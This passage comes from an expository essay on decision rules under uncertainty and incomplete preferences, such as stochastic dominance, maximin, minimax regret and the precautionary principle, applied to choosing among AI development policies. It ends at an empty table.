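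Checking one outcome at a time isn't enough when some outcomes are unranked. Suppose the continued world and late flourishing are unranked relative to each other, and both are better than catastrophe and worse than early flourishing. Gamble 1 has equal chances of early flourishing and catastrophe. Gamble 2 has equal chances of the continued world and late flourishing. Gamble 1 has the higher chance of early flourishing. Each gamble has a one-half chance of an outcome at least as good as the continued world, because late flourishing is unranked against it, and likewise a one-half chance of an outcome at least as good as late flourishing. Gamble 1 therefore passes every check, although Gamble 2 has no chance of catastrophe. Comparing the chances of getting any of the three outcomes better than catastrophe prevents this mistake, since Gamble 2 is certain to produce one of them and Gamble 1 has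 only a one-half chance.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) states its rule in terms of single outcomes, so Gamble 1 would pass it. The paper's main example gives the same result under either version of the rule.

The proof by steps still works with sets because, on any valuation that respects the ranking, the outcomes worth at least a given number of points form such a set. Suppose early and late flourishing are equally good and the continued world is unranked against both. Delay still dominates Proceed, and Forgo is unranked against both. People can therefore agree to choose Delay over Proceed without settling whether the world needs superintelligence.

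### The puzzle of opaque sweetening

Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes a puzzle about people with incomplete preferences. Francis and Gustafsson illustrate it with someone who can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar a year in either career wouldn't make the person prefer it. The person chooses between two gambles, in each of which a fair coin decides the career.

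| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | lawyer | poet |
| Sweetened | poet + $1 | lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble offers the same chance of each career with a dollar more, so it dominates. But whichever way the coin lands, the two gambles lead to different careers, and the person doesn't prefer either career with the extra dollar to the other without it. They therefore know in advance that the sweetened gamble won't give them an outcome they prefer to the one they would otherwise have had. Some philosophers conclude that they may choose either gamble. The same problem arises for AI policies if one leads to the continued world in exactly the futures where another leads to late flourishing.

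Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for using dominance even here. Tarsney agrees, because he thinks the choice shouldn't depend on how we pair up possible histories. We compared "plain and lawyer" with "sweetened and poet" because both follow heads. If we instead compare "plain and lawyer" with "sweetened and lawyer", and do the same for poet, the sweetened gamble is better in both comparisons.

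One opposing argument is that people may defer to what they would prefer if they knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't always right. Suppose one gamble pays a small bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. Someone who knew the result would prefer one of them, but someone who doesn't know should be indifferent. They also argue that people should care about the reasons behind their preferences. In the career example, fulfilment favours neither gamble overall, and money favours the sweetened one by a dollar.

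Their positive argument uses a third outcome that is worse in every way. Suppose the unranked outcomes are eating an apple and eating an orange, and the third is swallowing poison. If a coin decides between the apple and the poison, nobody should care which comes with heads, and the same is true of the orange and the poison. Now suppose there are three equally likely states, with the apple in the first, the orange in the second and the poison in the third. Swapping apple with poison, then poison with orange, then apple with poison again leaves the orange in the first state, the apple in the second and the poison in the third. None of these swaps matters, so swapping the apple with the orange can't matter either. The career gambles have the same structure, so exchanging lawyer and poet is neutral, and the extra dollar then makes the sweetened gamble better.

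This argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that people comparing two gambles can ignore states in which both have the same result. Both assumptions are plausible, and abandoning dominance doesn't avoid trouble with transitivity. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it forbids people to prefer one option to another that never does worse.

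Accepting this view of dominance also affects Negative Dominance, the principle that a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of the first gamble's outcomes to at least one of the second's. Francis and Gustafsson reject it. They imagine a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount would choose the certain package, even if they couldn't rank it against either outcome of the flip. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has explored keeping Negative Dominance, which requires giving up the standard assumption that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes their order.

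### How background uncertainty creates dominance

On valuation A, Delay has a higher expected value than Proceed but doesn't first-order dominate it. Tarsney argues that in many such cases, the option with the higher expected value does dominate once people account for how little they know about the rest of the world. Someone who cares about total value doesn't know how much value exists apart from the present choice, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are or how well past creatures lived. This unknown amount is added to the result of every policy.

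Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or lose one, and the alternative is to do nothing. Taken alone, neither option dominates, but the gamble can dominate once an uncertain background total is added to both. For any threshold, saving two lives lifts the total over it if the background is less than two lives below, and losing one life drops the total under it if the background is less than one life above. The range below the threshold is twice as wide as the range above, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching the threshold unless the background is more than twice as densely concentrated in the upper range. If this isn't the case at any threshold, the gamble dominates.

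Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) that if X has a higher average than Y, there is some random amount Z, independent of both, such that X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z. Adding more independent noise to Z preserves the dominance. For any finite list of gambles, a single Z can lead everyone who respects dominance to prefer the gambles with higher averages. The theorem doesn't show that anyone actually faces such noise.

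Tarsney gives a condition for dominance that people can check against their own uncertainty. On valuation A, Delay has a 0.15 higher chance than Proceed of reaching each level up to 90 points, a total advantage of 0.15 × 90 = 13.5. It has a 0.60 lower chance of reaching each of the last ten levels, a total disadvantage of 0.60 × 10 = 6. The advantage is 2.25 times the disadvantage, so Delay dominates if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2.25 within any range of 100 points.

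This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially, a direct calculation shows that Delay dominates both Proceed and Forgo once the middle half of the distribution is more than about 75 points wide.

The background has to be independent of the policy, and its tails must not shrink too fast. A normal distribution fails the second condition because its density falls by ever larger factors further out. Tarsney thinks the tails of our real uncertainty are thick enough, since giving any credence to a thick-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution thick-tailed. He also thinks the middle half of the overall distribution spans at least a billion lives. That is large compared with the stakes of most decisions. But a successful superintelligence might affect a large part of the universe, and then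 only what lies beyond its reach would count as background.

### Small chances of large benefits

Background uncertainty brings the threshold for stochastic dominance much closer to the threshold for higher expected value in ordinary gambles than in long shots. Tarsney considers background uncertainty that follows a Laplace distribution, with 95 per cent of the probability within 500 lives of the centre, and a gamble with a one-half chance of causing one death. If the gamble can also save two lives, it has a higher expected value than doing nothing when the chance of saving them is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing when that chance is above about 0.252. If it can save 2,000 lives, the thresholds are 0.00025 for expected value and about 0.003 for dominance, about 12 times as high.

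For a choice between saving a few lives for certain and a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit, the threshold probability is roughly the number of lives saved divided by the width of the middle half of the background. With 10 lives and a width of a billion, it is about one in 100 million. Below that, the long shot doesn't dominate, however large the benefit. Tarsney proposes that people may choose any option that no other option dominates, so they could refuse the long shot without treating small probabilities as zero. They could also decline to pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game.

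Sempere objects that Tarsney's rule leaves too many choices undecided. Without background uncertainty, it would let someone choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.50 chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney agrees that this would be the wrong choice, and relies on background uncertainty to rule it out in practice.

The right choice could also depend on the welfare of creatures in distant galaxies, which may seem odd. Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, who can choose 100 happy years for certain or a one-in-ten chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a machine will then add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands, the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, and it is hard to see why he would refuse it. A more serious problem is that the universe may be infinite. Tarsney admits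 that his argument would then need a way of comparing infinite worlds, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

For AI policy, the argument's main limitation is that it assumes an agreed scale for adding the value of a policy's result to the value of everything else. Wide enough background uncertainty makes Delay dominant on valuation A, Forgo on B, and Proceed on C. It can therefore help people decide how to treat tiny probabilities, but not how to value the outcomes.

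### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

When no policy dominates, people who agree about values and probabilities can still choose differently because of their attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule that accounts for these attitudes, risk-weighted expected utility, which *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains and applies. The rule uses the same steps as the expected-value formula but replaces each probability p with R(p), where R rises from 0 to 1. If R squares the probability, for example, a 0.60 chance of moving up a step counts as only 0.36, so the worst outcome gets extra weight.

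| Weight on a chance p | Proceed | Delay | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 60 | 67.5 | 40 |
| p² | 36 | 50.6 | 40 |
| p³ | 21.6 | 38.0 | 40 |

Delay scores higher than Proceed in every row, and Forgo scores higher than Delay once the power reaches about 2.8. Under Buchak's rule, a policy that first-order dominates another always scores higher, because R(p) increases with p. Neither Delay nor Forgo dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the power.

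Someone can be risk-averse in this way even if each additional benefit is worth as much to them as the last. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first, and Buchak's rule also ranks the first higher if the power is 1.03 or more.

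Background uncertainty greatly narrows these differences. Someone who cubes probabilities ranks Forgo first if they consider only the table. If they apply the same rule to the total value of the world, and their background uncertainty is wide enough, they must choose Delay because it then dominates.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew uses Buchak's rule to challenge longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a top priority. In his model, a donor can support a charity that reduces the risk of human extinction, support one that brings about a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

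| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The charity that prevents extinction has the highest expected value, about a billion happy years more than doing nothing.

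With a power of 1.5, Buchak's rule reverses the order. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the rule gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the charity that ends humanity ranks highest. On these numbers, the switch happens at a power of about 1.4. That is only moderate risk aversion, since even at a power of 1.5 Sheila would swap an even chance of seeing 100 new species for a certain 36.

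Pettigrew suggests that the conclusion might apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a climber leading seven others roped to her. Three of the eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, and she can't consult anyone. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more risk-averse when a decision could harm others. Many readers will take the conclusion about extinction as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong. Pettigrew doesn't take a position on what to conclude.

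Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case by the leader's duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. The same duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

They add that it is hard to follow the risk attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who will exist. Suppose having a child now would produce a cautious person with a risky life, and waiting would produce a different, adventurous person with a safe one. If the parents don't wait, their child's attitude favours waiting, and if they do wait, their child's attitude favours not waiting. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* similarly argues that there is no known way to combine people's risk attitudes that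 both respects them and works when different choices create different populations.

These replies don't help a donor who is personally risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that such a donor may do more good by preventing a miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, than by hastening extinction. Moving probability from a miserable future to a good one is also better than moving the same amount to extinction. This follows from first-order dominance, so it holds for any attitude to risk and doesn't depend on Buchak's rule. Nearly everyone would refuse to cooperate with a plan to end humanity, so any attempt would probably involve violence and might make a miserable future more likely.

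Tarsney's argument suggests another reply. In Pettigrew's model, the expected upside of the charity that prevents extinction is about 100 times its downside. With enough independent uncertainty about the value of the world, supporting that charity would stochastically dominate doing nothing, even for a very risk-averse donor. If this background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, Tarsney's condition holds when the middle half of the distribution spans more than about 6 × 10^18 happy years. But Pettigrew's model counts only human pleasure and pain, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so uncertainty about past lives is far too small. The reply works only for people who also count the welfare of other beings and are very unsure how much of it there is.

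The illustrative table can produce a similar result. Suppose again that one catastrophe in ten brings permanent mass suffering worth −1,000 and the rest are extinctions worth 0. With valuation A and squared probabilities, Proceed scores about −42, Delay about 1 and Forgo 40. Certain extinction would score 0, above Proceed but far below Forgo. But if the continued world had a 2 per cent chance of equally bad suffering, Forgo would score about −1, slightly below certain extinction.

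## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

Stochastic dominance doesn't require people to agree on how much better one outcome is than another, but they still have to agree on how likely each outcome is. Some decision rules use no probabilities. Others use a range of probabilities, so people who disagree about the risk can at least start from the same calculation. On valuation A, these rules recommend different policies, and the recommendations often depend on which futures the analyst has listed.

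### Best and worst cases

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, chooses the policy whose worst outcome across the listed futures is best. Proceed and Delay can both end in catastrophe, worth 0, and Forgo is worth 40 in every future, so maximin picks Forgo. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it gives the same answer on valuations A, B and C.

But maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how much value the safe option gives up. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001 per cent chance that its trials missed a serious long-term danger. Under maximin, the regulator should reject it. Likewise, Forgo would still be the maximin choice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million and the continued world were worth 1 point instead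 of 40.

The result also depends on treating Forgo as perfectly safe. If the analyst replaces Forgo's average of 40 with separate outcomes of 50 and 0, to allow for other catastrophes, all three policies have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin ranks them equally. A variant called leximin, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) discusses as background to training AI agents, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are 100 for Proceed, 90 for Delay and 50 for Forgo, so leximin ranks Proceed first. A small change in how the analyst describes Forgo can therefore move the choice from a permanent ban to the fastest possible launch.

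The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that counts the best case as well as the worst. If the best case gets a weight of α (alpha) and the worst case gets 1 − α, the scores are 100α for Proceed, 90α for Delay and 40 for Forgo. Proceed wins if α is above 0.4, and Forgo wins if α is below 0.4. Delay never wins, because its worst case is as bad as Proceed's and its best case is slightly worse. Delay's 90 points in S2, where Proceed scores nothing, don't affect the result.

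The weight α measures how optimistic the planner chooses to be, so evidence about AI can't show which weight is right. Phillips-Robins quotes the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who think maximin and its opposite, choosing the policy with the best possible outcome, are "equally rational" when people have no credible probabilities. If so, the planner can't decide between Forgo and Proceed by reason alone.

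### Equal weights

A planner with no reason to think one future more likely than another could treat them all as equally likely. Each of the four futures then has a probability of 0.25, and the scores are 50 for Proceed, 45 for Delay and 40 for Forgo. Unlike Hurwicz's rule, this one uses every listed outcome.

The result of equal weighting depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, and there is no single correct way to do this. In S2, for example, Delay might be necessary because the technical problem is hard, or because regulators need time to build expertise. If the analyst lists these as two futures, for a total of five, Delay wins with 54 points to 40 for each of the others. If the analyst instead splits S3 into three ways that superintelligence could prove fatal, Forgo wins with 40 points, ahead of Proceed with about 33 and Delay with 30. Equal weights are therefore not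 neutral, because each split gives more probability to the future that the analyst has described in more detail.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. In S2, for example, Delay is worth 90 and Proceed is worth 0, so the regret of choosing Proceed is 90. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. The rule requires a valuation of the outcomes, because it compares differences in their value, but it doesn't require probabilities.

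| Policy | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Largest regret | Largest regret without S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Delay | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Forgo | 60 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With all four futures in the table, minimax regret picks Forgo. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Maximin also picks Forgo here, but if the analyst removes S4, maximin still picks Forgo while minimax regret picks Delay. If the analyst removes S2 instead, minimax regret picks Proceed, which has a largest regret of 40.

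Someone who thinks that no careless developer could overtake the careful ones would leave S4 out. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of it would have to decide whether that is enough to include S4, which would then count as much as it would at 50 per cent. The rule therefore still requires a judgement about probability, but only a yes or no for each future. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which discusses both maximin and minimax regret, describes decision theory as dealing with "known unknowns", and neither rule protects against a future that nobody has listed.

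Minimax regret also depends on which policies are available. If Delay is impossible, the largest regret is 40 for Proceed and 60 for Forgo, so the rule picks Proceed. If Delay becomes possible, the rule picks Forgo instead. This violates contraction consistency, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls this perhaps the most central condition in the abstract theory of choice. A defender of minimax regret can reply that Delay's availability matters, because launching too early in S2 is a worse mistake if waiting would have led to flourishing. But a government using the rule could then change the choice between a ban and a launch by adding a proposal it has no intention of adopting.

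### Ranges of probabilities

Planners usually know something about the probabilities, even if they can't agree on exact figures. Suppose they agree on 0.25 for S2 and 0.15 for S3, but disagree about how close the careless developer is. S4's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3, and S1's is 0.6 minus S4's. These are imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities used where no single number is justified.

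Proceed succeeds in both S1 and S4, so its expected value is 60 across the whole range of probabilities for S4. Delay succeeds in S1 but not in S4, so its expected value falls from 76.5 to 49.5 as S4's probability rises. Forgo stays at 40. Delay is better than Proceed when S4's probability is below about 0.18.

Gamma-maximin extends maximin to sets of probabilities by picking the policy with the highest minimum expected value across the set. Here that is Proceed, with 60 points to Delay's 49.5 and Forgo's 40. If the range is a single probability, the rule is the same as maximising expected value, and if the range includes every possible probability, it is the same as ordinary maximin. The rule favours the fast launch in this example because the planners are unsure only about a danger that delay creates. If they agreed that S4's probability was at most 0.15, Delay's minimum would be 63 and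 the rule would pick Delay. The planners no longer have to agree on one number, but the choice can depend on where they set the end of the range.

*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) applies regret to sets of probabilities. For each policy, the planner finds the most its expected value could fall short of another policy's. Proceed can fall short of Delay by up to 16.5 points, Delay can fall short of Proceed by up to 10.5, and Forgo can fall short by up to 36.5. The rule picks Delay because its maximum shortfall is the smallest, so two cautious rules lead to opposite choices from the same probabilities and values.

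A more modest approach is to exclude a policy only if another policy beats it on every admissible probability. This is the unanimity rule applied to disagreement about probabilities instead of valuations. It excludes Forgo, because Proceed is always worth 20 points more, and leaves the choice between Proceed and Delay open. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter condition, called E-admissibility, keeps only policies that are best on at least one admissible probability. Here it gives the same result, but the two conditions can differ. Suppose a partial delay has an expected value that falls steadily from 62 to 55 as S4's probability rises. At each admissible probability, either Proceed or Delay is better than the partial delay, but neither is better at all of them, so only E-admissibility excludes it.

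Critics think E-admissibility permits too much. In response, Levi and others first remove every policy that isn't E-admissible, then apply gamma-maximin to the rest. Stewart presents this two-step rule as a way to make precaution acceptable to people who believe in weighing costs against benefits. In the example with S4 between 0 and 0.3, the rule picks Proceed.

A supporter of precaution may find the order of steps in the two-step rule hard to accept. Suppose a planner knows only that the world is in either S2 or S4. Proceed is fatal in S2 and Delay is fatal in S4. Gamma-maximin picks Forgo, which is certain to be worth 40. But whatever the probability of S4, either Proceed or Delay has an expected value above 47, so Forgo is never the best policy. The two-step rule rejects it at the first step, leaving Proceed and Delay, either of which might make catastrophe certain. Stewart describes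 an alternative by the philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors that reverses the order by avoiding catastrophe before maximising expected value, and so would pick Forgo here.

### What several rules recommend on climate change

Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, tested several of these rules on the same set of policies. They took simplified versions of three climate models that economists use (DICE, FUND and PAGE) and added a fourth in which burning fossil fuels doesn't warm the planet. They combined each climate model with the same economic model, worked out the best policy for each, and calculated how well that policy would do if one of the other climate models were true. The carbon prices below are starting prices, and the unit of welfare is arbitrary.

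| Policy designed for | Carbon price per ton of carbon | Lowest welfare | Average of highest and lowest | Largest regret | Largest regret without denial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $76 | 729.134 | 729.423 | 0.273 | 0.042 |
| FUND | $51 | 729.095 | 729.466 | 0.148 | 0.039 |
| PAGE | $47 | 729.080 | 729.467 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| Denial of human-caused warming | $0 | 728.518 | 729.252 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

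Maximin picks the DICE policy, because temperatures respond most strongly to emissions in that model. Minimax regret picks the PAGE policy. Hurwicz's rule with equal weight on the best and worst cases also picks PAGE, but by only a thousandth of a unit. Choosing by the best case alone leads to no carbon price, because welfare is highest if the denial model is true. Dropping the denial model changes the minimax regret choice from PAGE to FUND, so the list of futures matters here too, but the carbon price rises by only four dollars.

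The rules agree much more closely on climate policy than on AI, and all but the most optimistic recommend a substantial carbon price, because unnecessary caution causes relatively little regret. The DICE policy has a regret of 0.273 if the denial model is right, less than half the 0.616 for the denial policy if DICE is right. The illustrative AI table has no comparable low-regret precaution, since the largest regret is 60 for Forgo, 90 for Proceed and 100 for Delay. Climate researchers still use minimax regret, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 possible states of the world.

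The same two economists studied a rule that lies between expected value and maximin. In *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers* (2017), the planner gives each climate model a probability but puts extra weight on the models in which welfare is lower, which is called ambiguity aversion. Without ambiguity aversion, a planner who gives the deniers' model a 30 per cent chance of being right sets a carbon price of $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. With a coefficient of ambiguity aversion of 800, the planner sets the same price even when that chance is 66 per cent. The coefficient has to be very large because total welfare differs by only about 0.2 per cent between the two models.

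Suppose S4's probability in the AI table is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. Delay then averages 63 points and Proceed 60. Under the same formula for ambiguity aversion, Proceed ranks above Delay once the coefficient reaches about 2.1. Unlike an expected-value comparison, this ranking depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 1,000 points to every outcome would keep Delay ahead until the coefficient was far higher, so the 2.1 threshold means little unless the scale's zero is meaningful.

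### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties include a precautionary principle, though they seldom mention maximin. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out several versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established the causes. Under the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to catastrophe.

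Applied to AI, the Rio version removes an excuse for inaction but doesn't choose a policy. The Wingspread version requires some precaution without specifying how much. Steel's version rules out an unrestricted Proceed but allows either Forgo, which phases out the technology, or Delay, which restricts it. But in S4 the delay itself causes the catastrophe, so a supporter of Proceed could cite the same principle against Delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection more generally. In *Precautions & nature* he calls the strongest versions of the principle incoherent, and Phillips-Robins reports his argument that a government can't use the principle to determine whether it is riskier to build AI systems or to refrain.

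Sunstein does accept a narrower principle. *Laws of Fear* defends maximin for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities scientists can't estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

### Is precaution inconsistent?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other conditions on rational choice.

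The first theorem concerns a rule that ranks policies by their chance of catastrophe and treats them as equally good if those chances are equal. Suppose two versions of Delay each have a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the first, this is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of permanent mass suffering, which is worse. In the second, the two chances are reversed. The rule treats the versions as equally good, but the first is clearly better, because other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. Stewart shows that the rule and this principle contradict each other. But as Stewart acknowledges, a supporter of precaution could drop the part of the rule about ties and look at other differences when the chances of catastrophe are equal.

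The second theorem uses a weaker form of precaution that is harder to reject. Under it, if two policies each have a non-negligible chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and one is sufficiently more likely to cause it, people should prefer the other. Proceed has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and Delay has a 25 per cent chance. If that difference is sufficient, people should prefer Delay even on valuation C, where Proceed has the higher expected value, at 60 compared with 37.5.

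Peterson's other main condition is that trade-offs must be possible. If a policy becomes less likely to bring a very good outcome and more likely to bring a moderately good one, some noticeable reduction in its chance of catastrophe should exactly make up for the loss, leaving the changed policy as good as the original. But if that reduction is large enough for the precautionary rule to apply, the rule requires people to prefer the changed policy because it is safer, so the two conditions conflict. Peterson also assumes that people can rank all policies consistently and never prefer a policy that does no better in any future.

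Boyer-Kassem defends the precautionary principle with three objections to Peterson's proof. The proof needs a list of possible outcomes, but many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, people who used chlorofluorocarbons didn't know they would damage the ozone layer. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein distinguishes uncertainty, in which people can describe the outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, in which they can't describe the outcomes either.

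Boyer-Kassem also rejects the trade-off condition, on the grounds that precaution means not letting ordinary benefits make up for a catastrophe. His last objection is that Peterson's rule compares policies only by their most likely fatal outcomes. Suppose one repair at a leaking nuclear plant has a 20 per cent chance of killing the crew in a single situation, while another could kill them in five situations, each with a probability of 10 per cent. The second repair looks safer when 10 per cent is compared with 20, although its total risk is 50 per cent.

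Peterson defended his result in a reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and suggested that a similar theorem might hold for outcomes that people can't rank. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could prove one. Stewart has now proved one by asking only which policies are acceptable, not which are better. His version doesn't require people to rank every outcome or compare every pair of probabilities. It also avoids the nuclear plant example because it uses the total chance of a catastrophic outcome. Stewart allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that precaution has any interesting application without such a list.

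The trade-off condition in Stewart's second theorem is very weak. It requires only at least one pair of policies, with the same possible outcomes and no negligible chances, in which the policy that is sufficiently more likely to be catastrophic is still acceptable. The precautionary rule excludes all such pairs, so the contradiction follows almost immediately. A supporter of precaution can avoid it by holding that no benefit could ever justify a sufficiently larger risk of catastrophe. This position is consistent but much stricter than what most people mean by "better safe than sorry". Stewart suggests the two-step rule as another way to give precaution a role.

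### Precaution in arguments about AI

An article in the law and security publication Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary, maximin strategy. It argues that governments shouldn't wait until they can measure the costs and benefits if regulation would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from maximin. Suppose inspections would lower the chance of catastrophe under Proceed from 40 to 20 per cent. The worst case is still catastrophe, so maximin ranks Proceed the same with or without inspections. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, where many policies would reduce the danger but none can remove the worst case. Gamma-maximin would favour the inspections because it takes account of how likely the worst case is, but the planner then has to supply a range of probabilities.

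Supporters of a precautionary principle sometimes try to avoid absurd results by applying it only to risks that are plausible enough. Phillips-Robins replies that setting this threshold requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to replace. He thinks American agencies should start with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but should also have to make a convincing case in words when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

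He goes further and argues that deep uncertainty, in which no one can give a probability, is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. Any choice of policy, even doing nothing, implies a view of the probabilities, so he thinks people should try to estimate them better.

The argument shows that governments can't avoid choosing, but not that their choices imply a single probability. In the example where S4's probability is between 0 and 0.3, a government that chooses Delay by expected value acts as if that probability is below about 0.18, and both 0.01 and 0.15 are consistent with that choice. Choosing Delay also doesn't show that the government used expected value, since the regret rule for sets of probabilities leads to the same choice.

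## Stress-testing policies against thousands of simulated futures

People who can't agree on probabilities can still work out what would make each policy fail. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for doing this called robust decision making. It grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s over computer models of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to fight Argentina over the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying they could use their models to gain insight but not to make predictions. In robust decision making, analysts run such a model many times with different assumptions and look for those that would make a policy fail.

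In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and ask what would have to be true for it to succeed. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward". Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best policy for it. People who dispute the prediction may argue for years and decide nothing, while people who trust it too much may choose a policy that fails when events turn out differently.

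### How the method works

The people involved in a decision first agree on their goals, the policies to compare, the uncertain facts, and a model that connects them. A computer then simulates each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate a policy's successes from its failures. The group uses these conditions to revise the policy or compare it with others, and repeats the process until it chooses a policy.

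The two main measures are regret and the share of futures in which a policy is good enough. The second requires a threshold, such as a maximum cost. Analysts can also combine them by counting the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a limit.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but the plan ignored climate change. RAND tested it in 200 simulated futures running to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the failures, but only in combination: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least 3 per cent less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect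 of climate change on imported water than expected.

The agency could then reduce the failures to about 30 by keeping the same early investments but checking supply against demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water reduced the failures to 25. Other additions would have removed nearly all of them but were harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the final plan.

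In another study, RAND examined whether a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would compensate the uninsured. The guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it. Both studies are useful illustrations of the method, but they are weak evidence that it leads to better decisions, because RAND both conducted them and judged their influence.

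### Nine futures for a launch date

Bostrom's life-years formula is simple enough to show the method on a small scale. Suppose the planner is unsure of two numbers. The risk of launching superintelligence today could be 5, 50 or 95 per cent, and the speed of safety progress, λ, could be 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 a year, which means the risk falls by about 1, 10 or 39 per cent of its current level each year. Together these make nine futures, and the table gives the expected remaining years of life for an average person alive today.

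| Initial risk | λ | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
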